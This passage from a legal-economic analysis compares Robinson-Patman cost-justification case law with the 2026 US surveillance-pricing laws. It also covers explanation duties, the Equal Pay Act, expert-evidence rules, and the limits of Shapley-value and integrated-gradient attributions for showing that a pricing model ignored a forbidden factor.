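American Motors won outright. The company sold Kelvinator and Leonard appliances to about 6,000 ordinary dealers and to four "merchandising distributors", including the tyre company B. F. Goodrich and two electric utilities. The four got discounts of up to about 3.4% on refrigerators and 4.4% on washing machines. The company said they cost less to serve because their own staff trained salesmen, planned promotions and did other work that its district managers did for ordinary dealers.

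William Warmack, the former FTC accountant, measured the difference. More than 75 American Motors employees recorded how they spent their time over three to four months. The study covered seven of the company's 19 sales zones for half of 1959, and three of them for all of the previous fiscal year. For 1959, Warmack calculated average savings of 5.94% of sales for Goodrich, 5.68% and 3.95% for the two utilities, and 6.04% for the fourth distributor.

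The FTC replied that 6,000 dealers could not form a homogeneous class, since they included small appliance shops as well as department stores with sales in the millions. Some bought more appliances than a favoured distributor did. In *American Motors Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1967), two of the three Sixth Circuit judges reversed the agency and ordered it to dismiss the complaint. They held that the dealers' size and style of business did not matter if the company bore the same kind of cost in selling to them. The company's sales manager had admitted that some dealers probably did not receive every service. The majority considered these exceptions inevitable and noted that the FTC had not identified any dealer that went without the extra services.

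Judge Battisti argued in dissent that the cost of the services had to be a reasonably uniform percentage of sales, and that it was not enough to show that every dealer received them. For example, if a district manager's monthly visit costs $20, it adds 5% to the cost of serving a dealer who buys $400 of appliances and 0.5% for one who buys $4,000. A 3.4% difference in price would be too small for the first dealer and far too large for the second. Battisti found no direct evidence in the record on whether the percentage was uniform. He suggested sampling dealers of different sizes and would not have required a study of all 6,000.

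The dissent seems closer to *Borden*, which required the dairies to rule out the possibility that their averages misrepresented some customers. The Sixth Circuit majority gave weight to the FTC's failure to find such a customer. The majority had better grounds for its point about quality, because Warmack had analysed each favoured distributor separately within each zone, whereas Borden had combined its two chains. A firm defending an AI model would much prefer the majority's approach to exceptions, because the firm has most of the data needed to find one.

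### The 1956 committee and Taggart's book

The advisory committee that Howrey appointed under accounting professor Herbert Taggart filed its report in February 1956. In *Taggart*, a review of the professor's later book, Shniderman (1960) notes that the FTC neither approved nor disapproved the report. The report still influenced the law when Clark cited it in *Borden* for the sentence defining a homogeneous class.

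The committee suggested that sellers could group customers by how they ordered as well as by how much they bought. A seller could separate large orders from small ones, immediate deliveries from scheduled ones, and orders placed at the factory from those placed at a branch. The Second Circuit pointed out that all three distinctions together would give Standard at least eight classes. Adding factors such as salesmen's time would create more, and Standard might have had to calculate a discount for every transaction rather than once a year. This objection, though serious in 1967, is weak for a firm whose software already calculates a price for every transaction.

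Taggart's *Cost Justification* (1959) reviewed about 27 cases, all but three of which had begun at the FTC. Shniderman reports that its main advice was to convince the agency's accountants, who might reject a technique they had accepted before. Even their approval might not be enough. The FTC's accounting division accepted Standard's 1958 study, as the company learned in June 1961, but the Commission rejected the rebates based on it the following March.

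Taggart thought legal proceedings were a poor way to settle accounting disputes. Shniderman, reviewing Taggart's book for lawyers, answered that judges and commissioners would still have to decide some of those disputes, and that past approvals could be persuasive but not binding.

Sellers were in the best position if they had prepared their cost figures before anyone complained. Copeland, drawing on Taggart, explains that early figures are evidence of good faith, are often more accurate than a later reconstruction, and may persuade the complaining party to drop the matter. But early figures were not essential. The FTC filed its complaint against American Motors in January 1959, and the special time records that Warmack used began after that, in March.

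Warmack could measure the visits after the complaint because the company's salesmen were still making much the same ones. A pricing model may not stay the same for as long. If a firm retrains its model every month and keeps no copies, it can't later run the version that set a disputed price.

### Five demands

The decisions can be read as setting five requirements for a firm's evidence, though no court has adopted the list as a legal test.

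1. The evidence is measured, not assumed.
2. It is true of the individual customer, not only of an average.
3. It covers the whole difference in price.
4. It shows that the permitted factor caused the difference.
5. It is open to checking by someone other than the firm.

The requirement that sellers measure their costs has the clearest support. The Second Circuit defended accountants' freedom to choose an allocation method, but said that a seller still needed "concrete and specific evidence" rather than "conjectural accounting estimates alone". A study could omit a cost if the omission did not help the seller. Warmack had no time records for American Motors' head-office sales staff, so he left out their cost. He judged that they spent proportionately more effort on ordinary dealers, in which case including it would have increased the savings.

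Clark allowed a group average only if it was "a valid and reasonable indicium" of the cost of serving any specific member. He allowed averages because a dairy could not practically set thousands of separate prices. A delivery firm whose model prices every order individually can't make that argument, though it may still lack a separate cost figure for each customer.

A seller had to justify the whole price difference because the Act permits "only due allowance" for cost, and *Morton Salt* required proof of the full amount of each discount. In practice, there was some tolerance for small errors. If the FTC had rejected every disputed accounting item, Sylvania would have failed to justify 0.87 cents a tube, about 5.6% of the price difference. Howrey considered that too small a gap to justify rejecting a study made in good faith, but he was writing only for himself. For part of 1959, American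 Motors' discount to one utility on laundry equipment exceeded the measured saving by about half a percentage point. The company had corrected this by trial, and the court ordered the complaint dismissed.

Courts required proof of what caused a cost difference because the Act requires the difference to result from "the differing methods or quantities" in which customers buy. Borden failed partly because its costs did not necessarily depend on who owned a store. Under the House report that Douglas quoted, a seller also could not charge general overhead to some customers and exempt others if it belonged to the business as a whole.

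These cases concern what caused the cost difference, not why the seller set the price. American Motors first gave discounts to three of its four distributors between 1939 and 1954, and in Battisti's view it had apparently done so without any detailed analysis of costs. It won because a later study showed savings large enough to cover the discounts. A law that forbids a factor altogether would have to require more. The delivery firm's $3 surcharge for a distant customer, described earlier, would pass a cost test even though past spending produced most of it. To satisfy a ban on using past spending, the firm would need to show that distance had produced the price itself.

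Support for the last demand is less direct, because none of these courts rejected a study solely because nobody could check it. One basis for it is the U.S. Supreme Court's repeated explanation in *Automatic Canteen* that the burden of justification belongs to whoever has the cost records "at his peculiar command". In *American Motors*, the FTC's lawyers adjourned the hearing from May to November 1960 to examine the data behind Warmack's report. Warmack died before they could cross-examine him, but they still had the records. An FTC accountant found that about 27 of some 14,000 contact reports had confused the two types of customer, which changed the result by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

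The FTC's accountants could check a cost study without making it public. Shniderman observed that by 1960 the agency was increasingly receiving studies under seal, so that sellers could defend their prices without revealing their business to competitors. But other sellers could not learn from the sealed studies what the agency would accept. Standard ran into this problem when the FTC refused its request to see a compliance report the agency had accepted from another parts seller, Guaranteed Parts. The Second Circuit thought the FTC should have made the report available, because it was relevant to whether sellers in general could meet the agency's standard.

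## What current laws ask firms to show about automated prices and decisions

The Robinson-Patman Act rarely helps a household that pays more than its neighbour. In 2026 several US states and cities addressed such differences by restricting surveillance pricing, which means using a consumer's personal data to set that consumer's price. Some of the new measures allow price differences that reflect cost, so a grocer may soon have to account for its delivery costs, much as the Chicago dairies did.

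### Surveillance pricing laws

Maryland's governor signed the first such law on 28 April 2026. According to the law firm Skadden, it bans food retailers and delivery services from using personal data to charge a consumer a higher price. Deciding whether a price is higher requires another price to compare it with. *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026) reports that the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, recommended using the retailer's real internal baseline price when it commented on a federal proposal in September. A delivery firm whose model prices every order separately may have no baseline. If one customer pays $9 and another $12 for the same delivery, the firm can call the $3 difference a discount for the first customer even if a regulator calls it a surcharge on the second.

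Connecticut followed on 27 May with a law that covers all retailers and also requires a disclosure at the point of sale. Both states left enforcement to their attorneys general.

New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act, signed on 23 July, goes further for groceries and household goods. Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act, Prohibiting ‘Surveillance’ Pricing for Groceries* (2026) explains that the act bans prices based "in whole or in part" on personal data, which includes anything reasonably linkable to an identifiable consumer. This covers home addresses, so without an exception a grocer could not charge more for delivery to a more distant home. The act allows price differences based on the "reasonable costs" of providing groceries to different consumers, as long as the price does not change more than once in 24 hours.

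The time limit could exclude some real costs. Suppose a van trip costs $4 at midday and $7 in the evening rush. The firm could raise its price once to match, but it would lose the exception if it lowered the price again that night, even though both changes followed its costs.

New Jersey is also the first state to let consumers sue over surveillance pricing, individually or as a class. They can recover three times their loss if the retailer acted wilfully. The two law firms describe the state's own remedies differently. Skadden reports that the attorney general can seek the greater of actual damages or $50,000 per violation. Morgan Lewis cites civil penalties of up to $10,000 for a first offence and $20,000 for later ones. The ban takes effect on 1 August 2027.

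California came close to a broader law. The California State Assembly's *AB 2564* (2026), an official analysis of the bill as it stood in April, describes an exception for price differences "based solely on costs associated with providing the good to different consumers". Public prosecutors could have sought penalties of $12,500, but consumers could have sued only for an order to stop the practice. Legislators amended the bill again on 21 August, according to CalMatters' *AB 2564* (2026), so the final wording may have differed. LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026) records that the state Senate passed it by 22 votes to 14 on 31 August. The Assembly then had until midnight to approve the Senate's changes but missed the deadline, so the bill never reached the governor, according to Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk*.

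California's AB 2564 would have counted random price differences between online customers as surveillance pricing. The Assembly's analysis quotes the bill's sponsors on an investigation of Instacart, a grocery delivery platform, in which shoppers at one Safeway saw the same dozen eggs at five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. If a computer picks such prices at random, no fact about the shopper affects them, and the system satisfies non-interference. It would still have violated the bill because the cost of supplying the eggs doesn't explain the variation, so under a ban of this kind a firm must prove more than that the forbidden data had no effect.

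The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), better known as the One Fair Price Act, has no general exception for costs. But its definition of personal data leaves out location data that a consumer knowingly provides, if the seller uses it to calculate "trip duration and mileage costs" for services such as delivery. Under this bill, our delivery firm could charge for distance but could not add a surcharge for customers whose frequent returns cost it money. New Jersey's wording might allow that surcharge.

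The definition also leaves out location data used to assess "local supply and demand conditions". The firm might therefore describe its $2 surcharge in postcodes where customers used to spend freely as a response to strong local demand. The attorney general might answer that the model learned the surcharge from individual spending records and so used personal data. The bill does not specify whether training a model on such records counts as using them to set a later price.

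Both houses of New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act in June 2026. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that it was still unsigned on 13 November, and that advocates feared Governor Hochul might use an unusual state procedure to weaken it even if she signed. The New York City Council passed a similar bill on 12 November, by 44 votes to 5. In early December, intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) still listed the city bill as awaiting the mayor's signature. The city bill would take effect a year after becoming law.

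| Measure | Status | Treatment of cost | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Signed July 2026, effective August 2027 | Exception for "reasonable costs", with a limit on price changes | Consumers and the attorney general |
| California AB 2564 | Failed in August 2026 | Exception for differences based "solely" on costs | Public prosecutors, and consumers seeking an injunction |
| New York State | Passed in June 2026, unsigned on 13 November | Allowance for distance and trip time only | Attorney general |
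| New York City | Passed in November 2026, awaiting signature in early December | Allowance for trip and delivery fees | City consumer protection department |

### What "solely" adds to "due allowance"

The word "only" in the Robinson-Patman Act's phrase "only due allowance" limits the size of the price difference, while California's "solely" concerns what the difference is based on. The same price can pass one test and fail the other.

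Return to the delivery firm's distant customer, who costs $3.20 more to serve than the nearby one, at 40 cents per extra kilometre. The firm could set the extra charge in several ways:

| Basis of the extra charge | Amount | "Only due allowance" for cost | "Based solely on costs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents per km | $3.20 | Passes | Passes |
| $1 for distance, $2 for heavy past spending | $3.00 | Passes | Fails |
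| 44 cents per km, to earn a 10% margin | $3.52 | 32 cents too much | Arguable |
| $1 per km | $8.00 | $4.80 too much | Probably fails |

A good cost study for the $3 charge would satisfy the older test. It would not help under California's wording, which includes "solely," because $2 of the charge came from past spending. The firm would have to show how its model arrived at the $3, and records of fuel and drivers' wages don't show that.

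The 44-cent rate is harder to classify. The firm computed every cent of the $3.52 from its costs, so it could fairly claim that the difference was based solely on costs. A prosecutor could reply that 32 cents of it is profit. Retailers commonly add a percentage to their costs, so a court would have had to settle this question early if AB 2564 had passed.

New Jersey's exception does not include the word "solely", so a firm that charged the $3 could argue there that its reasonable costs more than cover the difference. A consumer would answer that the ban covers prices based even "in part" on personal data, and that the exception should not allow the part that came from spending records. The consumer seems to have the better argument, since otherwise a retailer could use any data it liked up to the limit of its costs. The word "reasonable" will probably also revive old disputes about shared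 expenses, such as how much of a depot's rent belongs to each order.

New York's bill uses "solely" for a different purpose. It lets most sellers give a discount "based solely on a consumer's prior purchase history" with them, if they disclose this and do not combine the history with other consumer data. Suppose the delivery firm takes 5% off for customers who have ordered every month for half a year. The firm may use past purchases to decide who gets the discount, but it must exclude nearly everything else it knows about the customer, including the address. If a model makes that decision, the firm has to vouch that dozens of other data fields had no influence on it.

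### Who would have to prove it, and from what records

The New York bill has no clause on the burden of proof, so courts would have to infer it from the bill's structure. In *Cunningham*, the US Supreme Court made the defendant prove exemptions that Congress had listed separately from the prohibition. State courts need not follow that reasoning on state laws. If they did, a New Jersey consumer would first have to show that a grocer had used personal data to charge more, and the grocer would then have to prove that the price difference reflected its costs.

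Under New York's allowance for delivery costs, the state might instead have to show that a firm used a customer's address for something other than distance or local demand. The allowance is part of the definition of personal data, and the attorney general has to prove that a seller used personal data. AB 2564 fell somewhere between the two approaches, since it provided that a retailer whose price difference met the cost condition was "not engaging in surveillance pricing." Small differences in drafting like these could decide who loses when the evidence about a model is inconclusive.

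New York's bill does not require firms to record how a model set each price. New Jersey requires loyalty schemes to give the state their disclosures within 14 days of a request, but these cover the scheme's benefits and data practices, not how an individual shopper's charge was calculated. Skadden advises retailers to document their pricing methods, their vendors and the personal data they use. California's analysts expected that the attorney general's office would have to review algorithms itself, at a cost they called unknown but potentially significant.

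Some of the privacy rules could make such records harder to keep or use. New York's bill would forbid a firm to retain personal data "for the purpose of facilitating surveillance pricing". The firm needs the spending record to test whether past spending affected an old price, so it would be wise to document that it keeps the record for testing. In New Jersey, a retailer may not use data from a permitted price difference for another purpose without consent. It is unclear whether an audit counts as another purpose.

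Many retailers will also rent their models. The New York bill exempts a service provider acting for a retailer unless the provider shows "reckless disregard" of the retailer's unlawful conduct. A small grocer could then face enforcement by the attorney general over a model that another company built and will not let the grocer inspect.

### Duties to give a reason

Other laws require firms to explain a decision but not to justify it. New York's present law on algorithmic pricing, in force since November 2025, requires the least. A seller that uses a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm must display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The seller need not name the data it used. Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) notes that the law survived a free-speech challenge from the National Retail Federation.

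The FTC proposed a fuller disclosure in August 2026. Under its draft policy, a business should disclose that a price is personalised, on what basis, and from which types of data, when consumers reasonably expect the price not to depend on their data. New York City's bill would let shoppers ask a business what personal data it considered in setting a price, and how.

For decades, US credit law has required specific reasons when a lender refuses an application. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, the lender must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered. The official commentary to Regulation B suggests ways to identify them in a scoring system, such as finding the factors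 on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed.

Suppose applicants who barely pass score an average of 40 points for payment history, 30 for income and 30 for length of employment. An applicant who scores 15, 28 and 27 falls short by 25, 2 and 3 points, so the lender should give payment history as the main reason. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, took the position that a lender cannot avoid giving such reasons by claiming that its algorithm is too complex. It added in a 2023 circular that a lender may not pick the nearest item from a standard checklist if that item is not the real reason. The basic duty to give reasons is in the statute and the regulation, so it does not depend on either circular.

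An accurate list of reasons can still leave out a factor that changed the result. Suppose the pass mark is 600 and an applicant scores 598. The lender reports the four factors that lowered the score most, by 40, 30, 20 and 10 points. All four reasons are true, but postcode took off another 5 points, and without that deduction the applicant would have passed with 603. Regulation B's commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A short list makes sense for someone who wants to improve a credit record, but a firm that has to prove postcode played no part needs to account for every factor in the score, including the small ones.

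The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The assessor, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, later supplied information that suggested the customer's credit was good, which did little to explain the refusal.

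The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the firm claims that an answer would expose trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. American sellers similarly gave the FTC their cost studies under seal.

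This ruling comes closer to what courts asked of cost studies, because it concerns the procedure applied to one individual and lets an outsider check the firm's account. But the firm only has to explain to that person how it used certain data, not prove that nothing else affected the outcome. The right to an explanation also applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The refused phone contract in the Austrian case qualified, but a $2 surcharge on groceries might not.

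Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system, in a field such as hiring or credit scoring, to make a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes pricing of life and health insurance but not ordinary retail pricing. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for uses on this list to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. "Main elements" is a modest standard, much like "principal reasons" in US credit law. A factor with a small effect could decide a close case without counting as a main element or a principal reason.

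### The burden under the Equal Pay Act

American employers have long had to prove that differences in pay rest on permitted factors, and owners of pricing models may soon have to prove the same kind of claim. Under the Equal Pay Act of 1963, a worker must first show that the employer pays someone of the opposite sex more for equal work. The employer must then prove that the difference results from seniority, merit, the quantity or quality of production, or "any other factor other than sex".

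In *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), the factor was the time of day. Corning paid its night inspectors more than its day inspectors. When it first introduced night work in the 1920s, state laws kept women off the night shift, and the men who took those jobs demanded more than the women on the day shift earned. Corning later opened the night shift to women, but the old difference in base pay continued. The US Supreme Court agreed that a premium for night work could be lawful, but it ruled against Corning because the company had not proved that its premium was based on a factor other than sex. The higher rate had arisen because men would not work for the wages Corning paid women.

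The night premium resembles the delivery firm's postcode surcharge. Shift and postcode both look permitted, and each can have a legitimate link to pay or price, but in both cases the amount came from an earlier practice that depended on the forbidden factor. To defend the surcharge under a similar rule, the firm would have to trace where the $2 came from, which is difficult if the model learned it from millions of old prices.

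Courts disagree about whether an employer can use previous salaries to justify paying men and women differently. When Fresno County's education office hired Aileen Rizo to teach maths teachers, it set her pay by adding 5% to her previous salary. The Ninth Circuit held in *Rizo v. Yovino* (2020) that earlier pay was not a factor other than sex, because it could carry past discrimination into the new job. The Seventh Circuit had accepted earlier pay as a defence in *Wernsing v. Department of Human Services* (2005). A firm that trains a model on its own past decisions would find the model's decisions much easier to defend under the Seventh Circuit's view.

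In *EEOC v. Maryland Insurance Administration* (2018), the Fourth Circuit specified more exactly what an employer must prove. Three women who investigated insurance fraud for the Maryland agency earned less than men who had done the same work. The agency pointed to the state's standard salary scale, which did not mention sex, and to the men's experience and qualifications. The court replied that someone at the agency had still chosen each new employee's place on the scale. To win without a trial, the agency had to produce evidence that left no real doubt that qualifications did explain the pay gap, not just that they could.

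American Motors successfully defended its discounts with savings it measured afterward. The Equal Pay Act sets a harder standard, because it requires an employer to show the actual reason for a pay difference, as California's "solely" would have. An employer can call the manager who set a salary and show notes from the time, but if a model set it, the employer needs other evidence of the reason.

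### Getting the evidence into court

Before a court weighs a technical explanation of a model, the firm has to get it admitted as evidence. In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires the party offering expert testimony to show that, more likely than not, it will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges may ask whether the method is testable, how often it errs, and whether other specialists accept it.

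This stage matters most to the party with the burden of proof. If a judge excludes the only expert who can explain a retailer's model, the retailer may lose its cost defence before anyone considers whether it is true. Even if an expert shows that an explanation method works well on small models with known rules, the judge could still ask for evidence that it works on the retailer's model.

A firm might instead submit a computer's output, such as a model's explanation of its own decision, without an expert. The federal judiciary's proposed Rule 707, published in August 2025, would stop firms from avoiding scrutiny this way. If machine-generated evidence would have to meet the reliability requirements for expert testimony when a witness presented it, it would also have to meet them without a witness. The draft exempts the output of simple scientific instruments. Public comment closed in February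 2026, and under the usual timetable for federal rules the proposal could not take effect before December 2027.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a family trust, a financial expert had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check a calculation of damages. He could not recall what he had asked it or explain how it reached its answer. The judge asked Copilot the same question on three court computers and got three slightly different figures, ranging from about $948,000 to $951,000. He found that this variation was enough to cast doubt on Copilot's reliability, and held that a lawyer who wants to use AI-generated evidence must disclose it so that the court can hold a hearing on its admissibility. The figures differed by only about 0.3%, so the lack of any way to explain the variation was a bigger problem than its size.

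In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas considered a district that rated teachers with proprietary software and could dismiss those who scored badly. The software estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. The software company treated its code as a trade secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the teachers' scores. Correcting one teacher's score could also change others', which made the district reluctant to fix errors promptly. The judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores.

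The Houston teachers could rely on the constitutional right to due process because their employer was a public body. Shoppers have no such right against a private grocer, but they may not need one if the law makes the grocer prove its defence. A grocer that kept its model secret would then be withholding the evidence it needs to win.

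## Attribution: dividing a decision among its inputs

A retailer that opens its model to a court still has to explain which inputs produced a disputed price. The usual tools for this are attribution methods, which divide a model's output among its inputs, much as an accountant divides a shared expense among customers. A retailer can run them without understanding the model's internal workings. Suppose the delivery firm charged one customer $11 when its average price was $8. It might hand the court a sheet like this:

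| Input | Share of the difference |
|---|---|
| Distance | +$2.00 |
| Postcode | +$1.00 |
| Order size | +$0.30 |
| Time of day | −$0.30 |
| Past spending | $0.00 |
| Total | +$3.00 |

The sheet resembles a very good cost study. It covers one customer, accounts for every cent of the $3, and shows a zero beside the forbidden factor. Its value to the firm depends on what that zero means.

### Shapley values and integrated gradients

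Dividing a price among its inputs is easy if the model adds up separate charges, but harder if the inputs interact. Suppose the firm charges $6 to deliver a small order nearby. A long distance alone adds $2, and a bulky order alone adds $1. A bulky order going far needs a bigger van, so the firm charges $11. Distance and size together add $5, and $2 of that comes only from the combination.

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to this kind of problem in 1953. Add the inputs one at a time, note how much each changes the price, and average over every possible order. If distance comes first, it adds $2 and size adds the remaining $3. If size comes first, it adds $1 and distance adds $4. The averages are $3 for distance and $2 for size, which sum to $5. These averages are the Shapley values. For a model with *n* inputs, the value for input *i* is

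φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. v(S) is the output we would expect if we knew only the inputs in *S*. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, this fraction is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned Shapley values into SHAP, now the common way to compute such shares for machine-learning models. SHAP takes the gap between the model's output for one person and its average output, and divides that gap among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions: the shares sum to the gap, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes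 more. The proof assumes a definition of "missing", and the choice of definition matters a great deal. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million sets *S*, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample of them.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suit neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly. The method starts from a reference input x′ and moves in a straight line to the actual input x, changing all the inputs together. At each step it measures the gradient, the rate at which the output *F* responds to a small change in one input, and it then adds these up:

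IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

These shares also add up to the difference between the two outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues considered this clearly desirable when the output's numeric value matters, and gave insurance premiums as an example.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both account for the full total but can divide it differently. Suppose a discount equals the smaller of two amounts, $1 earned by living nearby and $3 earned by placing a large order, so the customer gets $1 off. Integrated gradients assign the whole dollar to distance, because the amount earned for distance set the limit, while Shapley values assign 50 cents to each factor. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give the example in abstract form, call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They also note that economists had already used both methods to divide the cost of joint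 projects. Standard Motor Products and the FTC had much the same argument over how to divide the fixed cost of a catalogue.

### An input the model never used

Calculating a Shapley value requires leaving inputs out, and there are two common ways to replace their values. These can lead to opposite conclusions about whether an input that the model ignores contributed to the decision.

Suppose the firm adds a $1 surcharge for far customers and none for near ones. Let x1 be 1 for a far customer and 0 for a near one, so the surcharge in dollars is x1. The firm also records x2, which is 1 for the outer postcodes and 0 for the inner ones. The model never uses x2. Half of all customers are far, and x2 equals x1 for 90% of far customers and 90% of near ones.

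A far customer in an outer postcode has x1 = x2 = 1. This customer pays a surcharge of $1 and the average customer pays 50 cents, which leaves 50 cents to divide between the inputs. There are two ways to calculate the surcharge we would expect if we knew only that x2 was 1. The first breaks the correlation between the inputs by setting x2 to 1 and drawing x1 from all customers, which gives 50 cents. The second keeps the correlation by drawing x1 only from customers who live in the outer postcodes, 90% of whom are far away, which gives 90 cents.

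| What we know | Expected surcharge, correlation broken | Expected surcharge, correlation kept |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the correlation broken, x1 adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and x2 adds nothing, so their shares are 0.5 and 0. With the correlation kept, x2 adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.2. The input x1 adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its share is 0.3.

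Both calculations are correct. The first measures whether the model used x2, and the second measures whether the output carries x2's information. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used a starker case in which x2 always matches x1, so the second calculation gives x2 half the credit even though the model doesn't use it. They argued that leaving out an input should mean breaking its correlations, because the question is what would happen if somebody changed the model's inputs by hand. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the correlations kept, but they approximated it with the version that breaks them. A judge therefore can't tell from the name "SHAP" which of the two was measured.

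*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that which version to use depends on the purpose. For loan applicants who wanted to change a model's prediction, the version that breaks correlations worked better. For researchers looking for the genes behind a biological outcome, the version that keeps correlations found more of the true factors when the model relied on only a few. A law that bans the use of a factor seems closer to the loan case. But breaking correlations makes the model price customers who could hardly exist, such as someone in an outer postcode 500 metres from the depot, and those prices affect how a real customer's price is divided among the inputs.

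Keeping the correlations doesn't show whether a firm is using one input as a proxy for another. Let x1 now stand for a postcode group with a surcharge, and x2 for heavy past spending, which the firm has removed from the model. The version that breaks correlations gives spending zero, while the version that keeps them gives it 0.2. But spending would get 0.2 whether the firm set the surcharge as a proxy for spending or worked it out honestly from parking times, because the calculation uses only the prices and the correlations between inputs, which are the same in both cases. Both the firm and a regulator would therefore have trouble using this result to show whether the surcharge was honest.

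A factor can have a small attribution share even when outcomes differ widely between groups. *FairLint-DL* (2026), which presents a tool for finding bias in neural networks, reports an example from a standard dataset called Adult. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, yet one racial group received the favourable prediction only about 56% as often as another. *FairLint-DL* suggests that race affected the predictions indirectly, through correlated inputs. That is plausible, but a gap between groups can have other causes, and these figures do not identify which inputs acted as proxies.

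*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version, which accounts for causes in the outside world. If past spending determines a customer's loyalty tier, the method can assign some of the tier's credit to spending. This makes it better suited to legal questions about proxies, but the firm would first have to persuade the court that it had identified the causes correctly.

### The choice of baseline

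The sheet compared the customer's $11 with the average price for all customers. Suppose the firm adds $2 in certain postcodes, where half its customers live. The surcharge then averages $1 across all customers, so a customer who pays the $2 has a postcode share of $1.

Now suppose the firm compares the customer only with others in the surcharged postcodes, who otherwise resemble the rest of its customers. Their average price is $9, so the gap shrinks to $2. Postcode's share of the gap falls to zero because everybody in the comparison pays the same surcharge. The model and the customer's price have not changed. The firm could defend this baseline as more natural because it compares customers with their neighbours.

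Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) constructed a similar case in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They explained the same decision twice, once by comparing it with a whole population and once with one of that population's two groups, and the credit moved almost entirely from one input to the other. They observe that in practice there is often no clear criterion for choosing the comparison group. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats the background data as defining an input's absence.

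A price discrimination law could partly settle which baseline to use. The Robinson-Patman Act compares two actual purchasers, so a seller could use the favoured buyer as the baseline, and the inputs' shares would then sum to the price difference in dispute. A law that forbids a "higher" price without naming a comparator leaves the choice open, and a firm would presumably choose the baseline that suited it.

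### What a zero can't establish

The zero beside past spending can appear even when the model uses that forbidden factor. Suppose the model adds nothing to the price for light spenders, $1 for moderate spenders and $2 for heavy spenders, and that a third of customers fall into each group. Past spending then adds $1 to the price on average. It also adds $1 for a moderate spender, so its share of that customer's price is $1 minus $1, or zero. Yet the same customer would have paid $1 less as a light spender.

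The firm would be caught if it also had to produce sheets for heavy spenders, since theirs would include a share of $1. Still, the example shows that a share of zero doesn't prove that the model ignored an input. In the version that breaks correlations, a non-zero share does prove that the model used the input, as long as it is calculated without sampling error, because an ignored input always gets exactly zero. The evidence is therefore more useful to an accuser than to a firm that bears the burden of proof.

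Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result, which covers any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares sum to the gap between the output and the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

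The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around the customer's actual value, and that the baseline includes some values outside that range. The class of possible models must include functions made of joined straight segments, which ordinary neural networks can represent. Under these conditions, for any share and any pattern of behaviour near the customer, some model has both.

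An input's share of a decision does not show whether a small change in that input would alter the decision. Suppose a price depends only on past spending, and a customer who has spent $1,000 pays $8. Under model A, everyone who has spent between $900 and $1,100 pays $8. Under model B, the price rises from $7 to $9 over that range. With one input, the share is the customer's price minus the average price. We can set the prices outside that range so that the average is $8 under both models. Past spending then has a share of zero in both, although a small change in spending alters the price only under model B.

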